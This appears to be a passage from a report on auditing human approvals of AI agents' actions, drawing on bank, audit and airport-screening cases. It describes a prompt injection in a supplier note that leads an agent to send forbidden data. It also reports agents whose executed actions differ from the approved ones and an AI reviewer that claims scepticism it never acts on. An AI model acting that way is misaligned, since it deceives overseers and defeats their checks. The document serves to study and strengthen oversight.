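Items also differ in difficulty, and an average can hide this, as it could at Community Bank of Texas. If Weller approves both calendar entries and payments for an agent, an auditor should compare payments with payments and look at the full spread of times. Longer and harder items normally take more time, so it is suspicious if Weller spends as long on a two-line change as on a 400-line one. The auditor should also check whether he works in batches. If he opens ten payments in separate tabs, reads them all and then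 approves them within 15 seconds, the short gaps between approvals will make it look as if he hadn't read them. The total time from opening the first payment to approving the last is a fairer measure.

### Work that the screen does not record

An approval page, like eQube, does not record checking done elsewhere. For example, a programmer may run an agent's code on their own computer before opening the page.

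Activity records from the other systems can solve this, but comparing similar items won't. If Reyes says she traced a customer's transfers in the account database, its log should show her search. Records of phone calls or test runs can support other explanations. If the firm keeps no such records, it should call a review impossible only if the work would not fit into the longest period in which it could have taken place.

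That period is short when an agent has only just written the request. Weller can't have checked the exact command before it existed, but he might have discussed the plan with the agent beforehand and recognised the command at once. If so, the log should contain that conversation.

### Leaving the window open

The hardest objection to answer is that people will adapt to the test. If Weller knows that the firm investigates approvals made in under 30 seconds, he can open a request, check his phone and approve it after 31 seconds. The time will then look plausible, as Centeno's 13-minute entries did, but he won't have reviewed the request any more carefully.

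A careless attempt to fake review time may show up in the distribution of approval times. If few of Weller's approvals took between 30 and 40 seconds before the rule, and half of them do afterwards, he is probably just waiting until enough time has passed. He could hide this by varying how long he waits.

Activity logs make it harder to fake a review by waiting. If the clock stops when Weller switches windows or does nothing for a minute, he has to come back and scroll to keep it running. But he can scroll without reading, and a simple script can move the mouse for him. Close tracking also penalises people who read on paper or stop to think, and employees may reasonably resent it.

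A firm can reduce the temptation to pad review times by using short times only to select reviews for a second look, without automatically penalising anyone or assuming that longer reviews were real. It also has to consider its other incentives. If managers rank reviewers by how many items they clear, as Cigna's monthly scorecards made easy to do, reviewers will probably respond to a 30-second minimum by approving many items just after 30 seconds.

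## What should the record show about what the reviewer saw?

Even an accurate record of how long a reviewer spent on a screen doesn't show what was on it. Suppose an AI agent at Reyes's firm asks Weller to approve an email to an outside accountant. The attachment, transfers.csv, has 400 rows of payments. The accountant should receive only Hale's payments, but rows 301 to 400 belong to other customers. Weller approves the email, and the system stores "Email with transfers.csv approved by T. Weller, 10:42".

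If the other customers complain, an investigator will want to know whether Weller could have seen their rows and whether he did. A log can record four facts that help answer these questions.

| Fact | In Weller's case |
|---|---|
| What was available | The whole file, in a folder he could reach |
| What the screen displayed | The recipient, the file name and the first 20 rows |
| What he opened | Nothing beyond the first 20 rows |
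| What he approved | Sending one version of the file to one address |

The stored line covers only part of the last fact. It gives the file's name but not its version, so if someone has edited the file since, the firm can't even establish what Weller agreed to send.

### 711 warnings, 18 of them visible

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London securities business wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. A unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

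At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings. Only 18 lines fitted in the box, and the software did not require the trader to scroll through the rest. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. The only other button was "Cancel all".

Traders could override soft warnings but not hard blocks, which stopped an order automatically. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England arm that supervises banks and large investment firms, reports that 65 of the 711 alerts were hard blocks, so the trader dismissed the other 646 with one click. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket, leaving $196 billion.

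The timing would also have shown this. The regulators put the pop-up at 08:56, without giving the seconds, and the orders began to reach Citigroup's trading algorithm at 08:56:40. The trader therefore had at most 40 seconds for the pop-up and the confirmation box that followed it, and would have had to read about 18 warnings a second to read them all.

But the timing can't show which warnings the trader had in view. The warning about the total size of the basket, which had a soft limit of $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. Someone reading a log entry such as "711 warnings displayed" could have concluded that the trader had it on screen. An accurate log would need to record which lines were visible and whether the trader scrolled.

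A copy of the screen can also help an honest reviewer. The trader did check the basket's size, in a field that normally shows its value. But the price feed behind that field was down, and the software substituted −1 for the missing price, so the field showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, so a log that recorded only "total value displayed" would have made the trader look more careless than a copy of the screen would.

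The confirmation box showed the total of about $196 billion without scrolling, and the trader still clicked "OK". So even a perfect record of what the screen displayed does not prove that anyone read it. The trader noticed the problem in a separate risk system at 09:07 and cancelled the orders about three minutes later. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

Other staff should have caught the error. The PRA found that one monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, so most of the alerts were in Citigroup's systems but never appeared on that team's screen. A second team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them.

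Citigroup settled, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million. The FCA called the pop-up poorly designed, but put more weight on the lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, and the London business added one, at $4 billion, 11 days after the error. That block would have stopped the order whatever the trader had read. For some of an agent's actions, too, a firm would do better to set a limit than to improve the approval prompt.

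### Signing a page before anyone has written it

A reviewer can also approve work that does not exist yet. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB (2022), sanctioned KPMG India and one of its partners, Sagar Lakhani, over the 2017 audit of a public company. Lakhani and his team signed off on dozens of blank work papers, the documents in which auditors record what they tested and found. The team later replaced the blanks with completed papers, many of them after the audit report had gone out. The original sign-off dates stayed in place, and the firm knew that its software allowed this.

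Centeno typed initials in 2021 that appeared to date from 2020. At KPMG India the sign-off dates were accurate, but the team filled in the papers afterward. The PCAOB found that the papers did not show when the team had completed and reviewed the work. It did not find that the completed papers were never reviewed. KPMG India paid $1 million in a settlement, and Lakhani paid $75,000 and accepted a one-year suspension.

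An investigator can check whether a document changed after it was signed off by comparing the time of the sign-off with the time of the last change. Some late changes are harmless, such as a corrected spelling, but the software can't reliably distinguish them from changes that matter. It should therefore mark the sign-off as out of date after any change and prompt the reviewer to confirm it.

Users of AI agents also approve actions in advance. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a permission prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The command `sed -i` edits files directly, so a user who picks that option approves edits that the agent has not written yet. The log should record those later edits as covered by a standing rule, not as individually approved.

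### Commands that hide their effects

A user can see a complete command in a prompt and still not know what it will do. Zhong and colleagues found 105 reports of file misuse in which user review had played a part. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent had asked, but the prompt showed a command and not its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

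The collection comes mainly from complaints on GitHub and other public sites rather than from a sample of ordinary use, so the 31 don't measure how often prompts are uninformative. Zhong and colleagues classed 158 of the 290 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses not yet shown to cause harm.

In the Codex example, the user had asked the agent to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense script that tested whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. A short command can be just as unclear. Another prompt was for approval to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. A user could not tell from that prompt what they were approving, however long they studied it. A log that included the prompt would at least show an investigator that the user had no basis for a decision.

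Zhong and colleagues' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area and lists the files the agent has modified, deleted or renamed. The user can then see what the commands did, without having to predict it, and accept or reject the changes. In a test with 11 tasks that had hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the harmful changes in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area, where a user could have rejected them, although the test doesn't show that a real user would have noticed them. Holding changes back can't help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS can also ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

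### Prompts that state the consequence

Another approach is to tell the reviewer what an action will do before it runs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this on requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains data the user has forbidden the agent to send.

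The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect. In the invoice scenario, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The volunteer still had to judge whether that was allowed.

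| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is less clear that stating the consequence helped. After adjustment, volunteers who saw the fourth screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the third, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

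The better screens also took longer. At the median times, reviewing 100 requests would take 55 minutes with the fourth screen and 27 with the first. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to keep reading, but a reviewer who sees one unsafe request a month might soon ignore the statement too.

A summary can also leave out what matters. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the fourth screen, the same number as with the third. The statements in the study were all correct, but when Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software that would have to produce them, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It did worse when it had only partial records of what the agent had done.

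Weller could therefore read a statement carefully, believe it and approve something harmful. The log should keep the statement exactly as he saw it, along with the events behind it, so that an investigator can tell whether he was careless or the software misled him. Hossain and colleagues also recommend displaying missing evidence as missing. Citigroup's software did this once, in a warning at the end of the 711 lines that the total size of the basket could not be found for lack of market data. In the field that the trader did check, the software filled the same gap with −1.

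### Whether the reviewer opened the evidence

If the approval screen shows only part of the evidence, the log should also record whether the reviewer opened the rest. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measured how much this matters, using an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. The result therefore shows how useful this record can be, but not how people behave.

The model checked 40 short briefs that another model had drafted. Each contained nine figures from companies' accounts, and Lijo had put one wrong figure into each of 12 briefs (30%). The model could check a figure only with a tool that displayed one line of one company's accounts at a time, and the tool's server counted every lookup. The model reviewed all 40 briefs under each of three sets of instructions. The counts of corrected errors are calculated from Lijo's published percentages.

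| What the reviewer knew about the drafts | Errors corrected, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The true error rate, 30% | 12 |
| A false error rate, 3% | 3 |
| The false rate, with advice to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified | 5 |

The reviewing model corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it had looked up a line that exposed it. In all 16 reviews that missed the error, it had never looked up such a line. The false error rate made the model check less, but didn't make it worse at recognising an error it could see.

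The reviewer's written comments were a much poorer guide. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the extra advice, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but then looked nothing up. Someone who read only its comments might have thought it was a sceptical reviewer.

People would probably not match the 20 out of 20. When the model looks up a line, the text becomes part of its input, but Weller can open transfers.csv without reading it. Even for the model, 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of more than 10%. The 16 misses are probably a better guide to human reviewers, because any reviewer, human or model, who never opens the only evidence of an error can find that error only by luck. At a real firm, though, Weller may have seen the evidence in another system, which Lijo's reviewer could not do.

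A log should also record which items the reviewer opened and how far into them they went, because the number of items opened isn't enough. In another part of the experiment, Lijo limited how many lines the model could look up, and it caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. An entry such as "attachment opened" would be the same whether Weller stopped at row 20 or scrolled down to the other customers' payments.

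### Binding an approval to one action

The log also has to show that the agent carried out the action the reviewer approved. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that a coding agent's executed action can differ from the approved one, and they recommend checking again if the details change after review. They don't describe how to detect such changes, but a cryptographic hash is a common way to do so.

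A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns data of any length into 64 characters. The same data always produces the same fingerprint, and even a small change produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. Lijo published the fingerprint of the financial data in his experiment so others can confirm they have the same data.

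Suppose an agent submits a $3,000 payment to account 5521 for Weller's approval. When he approves it, the system calculates a fingerprint of the exact request, say 7c1e (invented and shortened), and stores it with the request, his name and the time. Just before paying, the system calculates the fingerprint again from the instruction it is about to carry out. If the agent has changed the amount to $30,000, the new fingerprint, say b940, won't match the stored one, so the system blocks the payment and sends it back to Weller for approval.

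A fingerprint protects only the data it is calculated from. If the fingerprint for Weller's email covers the file name but not the 400 rows, someone can change the rows after he approves, much as KPMG India's staff filled in signed papers. For `python3 setup.py`, the fingerprint has to cover the script and any other code the script runs. Each request also needs its own serial number, and the system has to reject a number it has already used. Otherwise an agent could make the $3,000 payment twice on one approval.

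A match proves only that the two requests are identical. It does not prove that Weller read the request, that his screen displayed it correctly, or that he was the person using his login. Identical requests can also have different effects. "Delete everything in this folder" has the same fingerprint after a colleague adds 50 files to the folder, unless the fingerprint calculation includes a list of the files.

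Someone with enough access could also alter the stored request and calculate a new fingerprint to match. In the same round of cases, the PCAOB found that staff at KPMG Colombia had altered audit documents before a 2016 inspection, and that the firm's poor control of administrative passwords had let people backdate changes. A firm should keep the fingerprints where its own administrators can't replace them, for example in write-once storage like eQube's or with an outside company.

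### The cost of keeping everything

The simplest way to record all four facts would be to save a copy of everything the reviewer saw, opened and approved. Storage would not cost much. At 200 kilobytes per image, one screen image for each of Velocity's 15.2 million alerts would take up about three terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Video of every session would need far more storage, and someone would have to watch it.

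Privacy is the harder problem. Images of Reyes's screen would contain customers' bank details and sometimes confidential draft SARs. Screen recordings would also capture employees' private messages. An agent's commands can include passwords, and a complete log would collect many such secrets in one place. Zhong and colleagues found that 17% of the cases of harm and demonstrated attacks they studied involved leaked secrets.

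A firm can reduce the risk by storing a reference to the exact version of each document, with its fingerprint, instead of another copy. But if the firm later deletes the document, anyone with the fingerprint can only check whether a copy from elsewhere is identical, and can't recover the contents. A fingerprint also doesn't reliably hide data with few possible values. If an approval could have been for any whole-dollar amount from $1 to $10,000, a computer can calculate all 10,000 fingerprints almost instantly and find the one that matches.

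Full copies of what the reviewer saw make the most sense for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and emails to outsiders. For a calendar entry, the firm could store the request and its fingerprint and accept that it may not be able to reproduce the screen later. Even for serious actions, the copy can often be small. At Citigroup, the 18 visible warnings, the values on the order screen and the confirmation box would have fitted in a few kilobytes of text.

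## Do refusals and planted errors reveal more than time does?

A log can show that Weller, the supervisor at Reyes's firm, spent four minutes on a request and opened every attachment, but not whether he would have stopped a bad request. Refusals seem to be more direct evidence because they show that a supervisor can say no. But the number of refusals means little unless the firm also knows how many requests he should have refused.

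### A hundred approvals in a row

If a share *p* of an agent's requests are bad, and Weller refuses all of those and no others, the chance that he refuses none of *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of requests that are bad | Chance of no refusals in 100 | Chance of no refusals in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

If 5% of requests are bad, 100 approvals in a row are strong evidence that Weller isn't reviewing properly. If 1% are bad, more than a third of perfect reviewers would also approve 100 in a row. So the 93% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts can't show how well people review them.

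The formula assumes that bad requests arrive independently, which they often don't. Regal escalated none of its 1,640 alerts. If 1% of alerts deserved escalation, a perfect reviewer would, by the formula, have about a one in 14 million chance of escalating none. But all of Regal's alerts concerned one customer, who may have been manipulating prices on many days or on none, so the true chance was much higher. An agent that misreads an instruction may likewise make ten bad requests in an afternoon and then none for weeks.

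A high refusal rate can also occur without any real review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are bad, and Weller refuses every tenth request without reading any. He refuses about 100, including about five of the bad ones, and approves the other 45 or so. He refuses good and bad requests at the same 10% rate, so his refusals are no better than chance, although his manager may think he is strict.

The gap between those two rates is the useful figure. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, it was 37 percentage points for volunteers who saw only a short description and 62 points for those who were told the consequence, so the second group was much better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

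The researchers could calculate this because they had written the requests and knew which were unsafe. A firm usually doesn't know which are unsafe unless it puts some known bad requests into the queue.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

A planted error is a known fault that a firm puts into a reviewer's queue to measure how often the reviewer catches faults. Airports have used this method for decades under the name threat image projection. Maguire and Dunn evaluated it for the US Federal Aviation Administration on a scanner for checked baggage. In the United Kingdom, regulations provide for it in the screening of cabin bags, and *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, by the contractor QinetiQ, describes more than 20 years of work on the threat images.

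While a screener looks at X-rays of passengers' bags, the software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to some of them, typically between 1% and 4%. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was an added image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, someone searches the bag. The system logs each added image as a hit or a miss.

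Planting threats also makes them less rare. People miss more targets when targets seldom appear, and a screener may never see a real bomb. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) attributes these extra misses to a shift in how people tend to respond when targets are rare. Someone who has approved 500 harmless requests from an agent may likewise come to expect that the next one is harmless.

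Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. To check whether the results reflected how well screeners find real items, they compared them with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray in their bags. Screeners found 79% of those items. Those who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. Their odds of finding the item rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in their planted-image score.

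That is better evidence than review times provided in Baysari and colleagues' experiment, where they did not predict correct answers.

Planted items can also show when attention fails. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes in its newsletter a study in which screeners under a high workload began to miss more planted images after ten minutes. Their hit rate fell by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on. EU rules limit image inspection to 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little research supports that particular limit.

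However, the system in Buser and colleagues' airport study did not record false alarms separately. It counted all the bags that screeners rejected, including many with ordinary problems such as too much liquid. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would have scored 100% on planted images. At a real checkpoint, the queue would soon make this obvious, but someone who refuses too many of an agent's requests may be harder to notice. A firm should therefore also check a sample of the refusals.

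### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose Reyes's firm plants 20 errors among 1,000 requests and Weller catches 12, or 60%. With only 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for his true catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%. For a colleague who catches 16, the interval is about 58% to 92%. These intervals overlap so much that the firm shouldn't use the results to justify paying the colleague more or sending Weller for training.

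Measuring a 60% catch rate to within five percentage points takes about 370 planted errors. If the firm plants errors in 2% of requests, Weller would have to review 18,500 requests to see that many.

A few planted errors can be enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything. Someone who catches 60% of errors has about a 1% chance of missing five in a row. If Weller approves five planted errors in a row, the firm has good reason to look at his work, provided the errors are not all of one difficult kind.

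Airports face the same problem when they compare screeners. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. They used a standard formula to predict how reliability grows with the number of planted items. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

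In the first half-year of their data, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that have consequences for a person, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. They calculated that a reliability of 0.9 would take 357 images per screener, nearly four times as many.

By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images per screener and 0.9 required 728, more than any screener had seen. Screeners were by then catching more than 90% of the images, so their scores differed too little to rank them. The earlier *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) had also found cabin-bag scores too unreliable for judging individuals, and recommended pooling results and keeping a large, representative library of images.

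In a 2026 test, Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the agent actions that people were approving. The test had enough people to estimate the group's refusal rate at between about 12% and 16%. But each person saw only one planted command, so the result shows almost nothing about how careful any one of them was.

### Re-examining what the reviewer approved

A firm can also have someone else re-examine a sample of real approvals, as a bank does with closed alerts in a lookback. The second examiner should not know what Weller wrote, because they might otherwise just agree with him. This measures how many real errors got through, rather than how many planted errors Weller caught.

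If the second examiner finds no errors in *n* approvals, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, the same limit as for Reyes's sample of closed alerts. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the error rate were 3/*n*, a sample of *n* would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. For 140 approvals, the limit is about 2.1%. If the second examiner finds only 80% of the errors, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

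Lijo turns this into a rule for when a firm may stop reviewing an AI system's work. The firm first works out the error rate below which review takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's experiment, a full check of a brief took 27 minutes and an error that reached the client meant a loss of 600 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. To show that the rate is below 4.5%, the firm needs about 3/0.045, or 67, audited briefs in a row with no errors.

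The calculation changes if a reviewer can stop checking at any point. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, and wastes 600 minutes if nobody finds it. If there is an error, the first minute of checking has roughly a one in five chance of finding it, which would save 590 minutes. Checking therefore saves time overall only if the error rate is above 5/590, or 0.85%, and it takes 352 clean audits to show that the rate is lower.

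The model that drafted most of Lijo's briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them, which put the upper limit on its error rate at 2.1%. Under the rule, the firm could have skipped the review. But Lijo acknowledges that the 140 briefs were not fully independent, because they drew on only 20 sets of company filings. If they counted as only 20 observations, the limit would be about 14%, and the system would fail the rule's test.

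The rule rests on standard statistics, but Lijo applied it to one AI drafting system and did not test whether firms that followed it let fewer errors through. It is also impractical for rare disasters, because a firm that could accept only one wrongful deletion in 10,000 would need 30,000 clean audits.

Planted errors and re-examination are more useful together, because combining them gives the missing rate of bad requests. Suppose Weller catches 60% of the planted errors, and the second examiner finds that 4% of his approvals were bad. If he catches real errors at the same rate and refuses no good requests, about 94 of every 1,000 requests were bad. He refused 56 of those and approved 38, which is 4% of his 944 approvals.

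His refusal rate should then be about 5.6%. If the log shows that he refused only 1%, or ten requests, then he approved about 40 bad ones. He therefore caught at most 20% of the real errors, a much smaller share than he caught of the planted ones.

### When planted errors are easier than real ones

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a formula that explains how such a gap can arise. The paper is mainly about AI models that check code written by other AI models, but it also covers people. The chance that an error occurs and gets past the reviewer is the average error rate times the average miss rate, plus the covariance of the two. The covariance is positive if the reviewer misses a larger share of errors in the kinds of work where the agent makes more of them.

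Suppose half of an agent's 1,000 requests are routine and half are complicated. The agent makes errors in 2% of the routine requests, and Weller misses 10% of those errors. It makes errors in 18% of the complicated requests, and he misses 70% of those errors.

| Requests | Agent's errors | Errors Weller misses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 routine | 10 | 1 |
| 500 complicated | 90 | 63 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 64 |

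Across the two kinds of request, the agent's error rate averages 10% and Weller's miss rate averages 40%. Multiplying these averages gives 4% as the share of requests with an error he misses. The true figure is 6.4%, because he misses a larger share of errors on the kind of request where the agent errs more often. The 2.4-point difference is the covariance between the two rates. If the firm plants errors evenly across both kinds of request, it will measure a catch rate of 60%, although Weller catches only 36% of the agent's own errors.

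The firm can fix this by planting errors where the agent tends to make them. It can also divide Weller's miss rate on the agent's errors by his miss rate on the planted ones, which here gives 64/40, or 1.6. Ghanem proposes this ratio as a measure of whether two checks are independent, where 1 means they are.

The covert tests suggest a similar problem at airports, where screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items in bags. A screener who catches 90% of planted images will therefore probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats. In Lijo's experiment, when the AI reviewer could check at least one line, it caught 89% of the planted errors that used another company's figure, but between 44% and 67% of each of the other kinds. A firm that planted only the easiest kind would overestimate how many errors its reviewer catches.

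### Ghanem's indicators

Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective human oversight, each with indicators that a firm could log or audit. The article contains no new experiment, so any evidence has to come from other sources.

| Condition | Indicator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Planted errors caught without the machine's help | Buser and colleagues support planted items, but did not test this version |
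| Time | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue | Short times can rule out a full review; longer ones don't predict a good decision |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records | Ghanem's argument only |
| Judgement before the machine's verdict | Share of decisions recorded beforehand; rate of disagreement | Earlier research suggests that deciding first reduces over-reliance |
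| Vigilance | Planted errors caught over time; refusal rate compared with the machine's measured error rate | Airport data for the catch rate; no test of the comparison |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | Ghanem's argument only |
| Authority to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in drills | Ghanem's argument only |

Comparing refusals with the machine's error rate is sensible because it addresses the main weakness of an approval rate. But Ghanem goes too far by claiming that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. At a 1% error rate, a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of finding nothing to refuse in 100 requests.

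Ghanem also predicts that when volume is high, a firm will catch more errors by letting the agent act within set limits and auditing a sample than by having a person approve every action. The 2026 studies of approval fatigue make that plausible, but Ghanem offers it as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Combining the signals

An auditor will often have several weak signals about an approval and want to combine them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of a firm's 1,000 approvals are nominal and 900 are real. Of the nominal approvals, 80% take under five seconds, and in 90% the reviewer opens no files. Of the real ones, 10% take under five seconds, and in 15% the reviewer opens no files. These real reviews may look nominal because the request is simple.

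The auditor picks a fast approval for which the reviewer opened nothing. Before considering these signals, the odds that it was nominal were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Fast approvals are eight times as common among nominal approvals as among the rest (80% against 10%), and approvals with nothing opened are six times as common (90% against 15%). Multiplying the odds by 8 and by 6 gives 48 to 9, or an 84% probability that the approval was nominal.

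That figure is too high because it counts much of the same evidence twice. Someone who opens nothing will usually finish quickly, whether or not the request needed more review. Suppose that among fast approvals, the reviewer opened nothing in 95% of the nominal ones and 80% of the real ones. Then 76 nominal approvals and 72 real ones have both signals, so the probability that such an approval is nominal is 76 out of 148, or 51%. If the auditor already knows that an approval was fast, learning that the reviewer opened nothing adds very little.

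Suppose the request contained a planted error that Weller missed. If the error was in an attachment he never opened, missing it is no further evidence that his approval was nominal, because a real reviewer who skipped the attachment would have missed it too. Missing an error on the approval screen is some evidence. For example, if 40% of the 72 real reviewers would have missed it there and all 76 nominal approvals let it through, the probability that his approval was nominal rises to 76 out of about 105, or 73%.

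A firm could estimate such figures by having staff review a few hundred old requests under observation and counting how often the signals occur together. Until then, an auditor should treat fast approval and unopened files as roughly one signal rather than two. Even at 73%, more than a quarter of the accused reviewers would have done a real review, so the result justifies re-examining the request but not punishing anyone.

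### Objections to planting errors

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted items. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with planted threats from their own airport. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, because the software had placed the threat oddly or because no terrorist would have hidden it there. One example was a gun on top of a small purse. They considered 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags. The researchers recommend planting threats in bags more often, but still in some trays so that screeners keep checking trays.

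Reviewers may also catch planted errors because they remember them. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught more planted images over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average catch rate approaches 90%, and Ghanem advises keeping test items secret and changing them regularly. A firm that supervises agents can adapt real errors from its own records, since these are less likely to look artificial.

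Planting errors also uses up attention. If a firm plants 20 errors in 1,000 requests and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviewer spends only ten extra minutes. The effect on morale may matter more. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found it ineffective and frustrating. Planted errors would make an impossible workload slightly worse, but they could give the firm proof that it was impossible. At airports, the immediate feedback may motivate screeners, who would otherwise almost never learn whether they were doing well.

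But the feedback can mislead. A screener who only ever sees fictional threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system says it added nothing. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend continuing covert tests. Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures, because it makes errors less rare. A firm that planted errors only in the month before an audit would learn little about how its staff review during the rest of the year.

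The most serious objection is that a planted error could cause real harm if the reviewer approves it. Airports avoid this because the bomb exists only on the screen, and Anthropic's dangerous command never ran. A firm should likewise block its systems from carrying out a planted payment or deletion, and the block shouldn't depend on the reviewer. If it plants a money-laundering alert about an invented customer, it also has to make sure nobody files a suspicious activity report about that customer.

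The firm should also keep a separate list of the errors it planted. Otherwise, an investigator who later found Weller's approval of an invented payment might think the payment was real.
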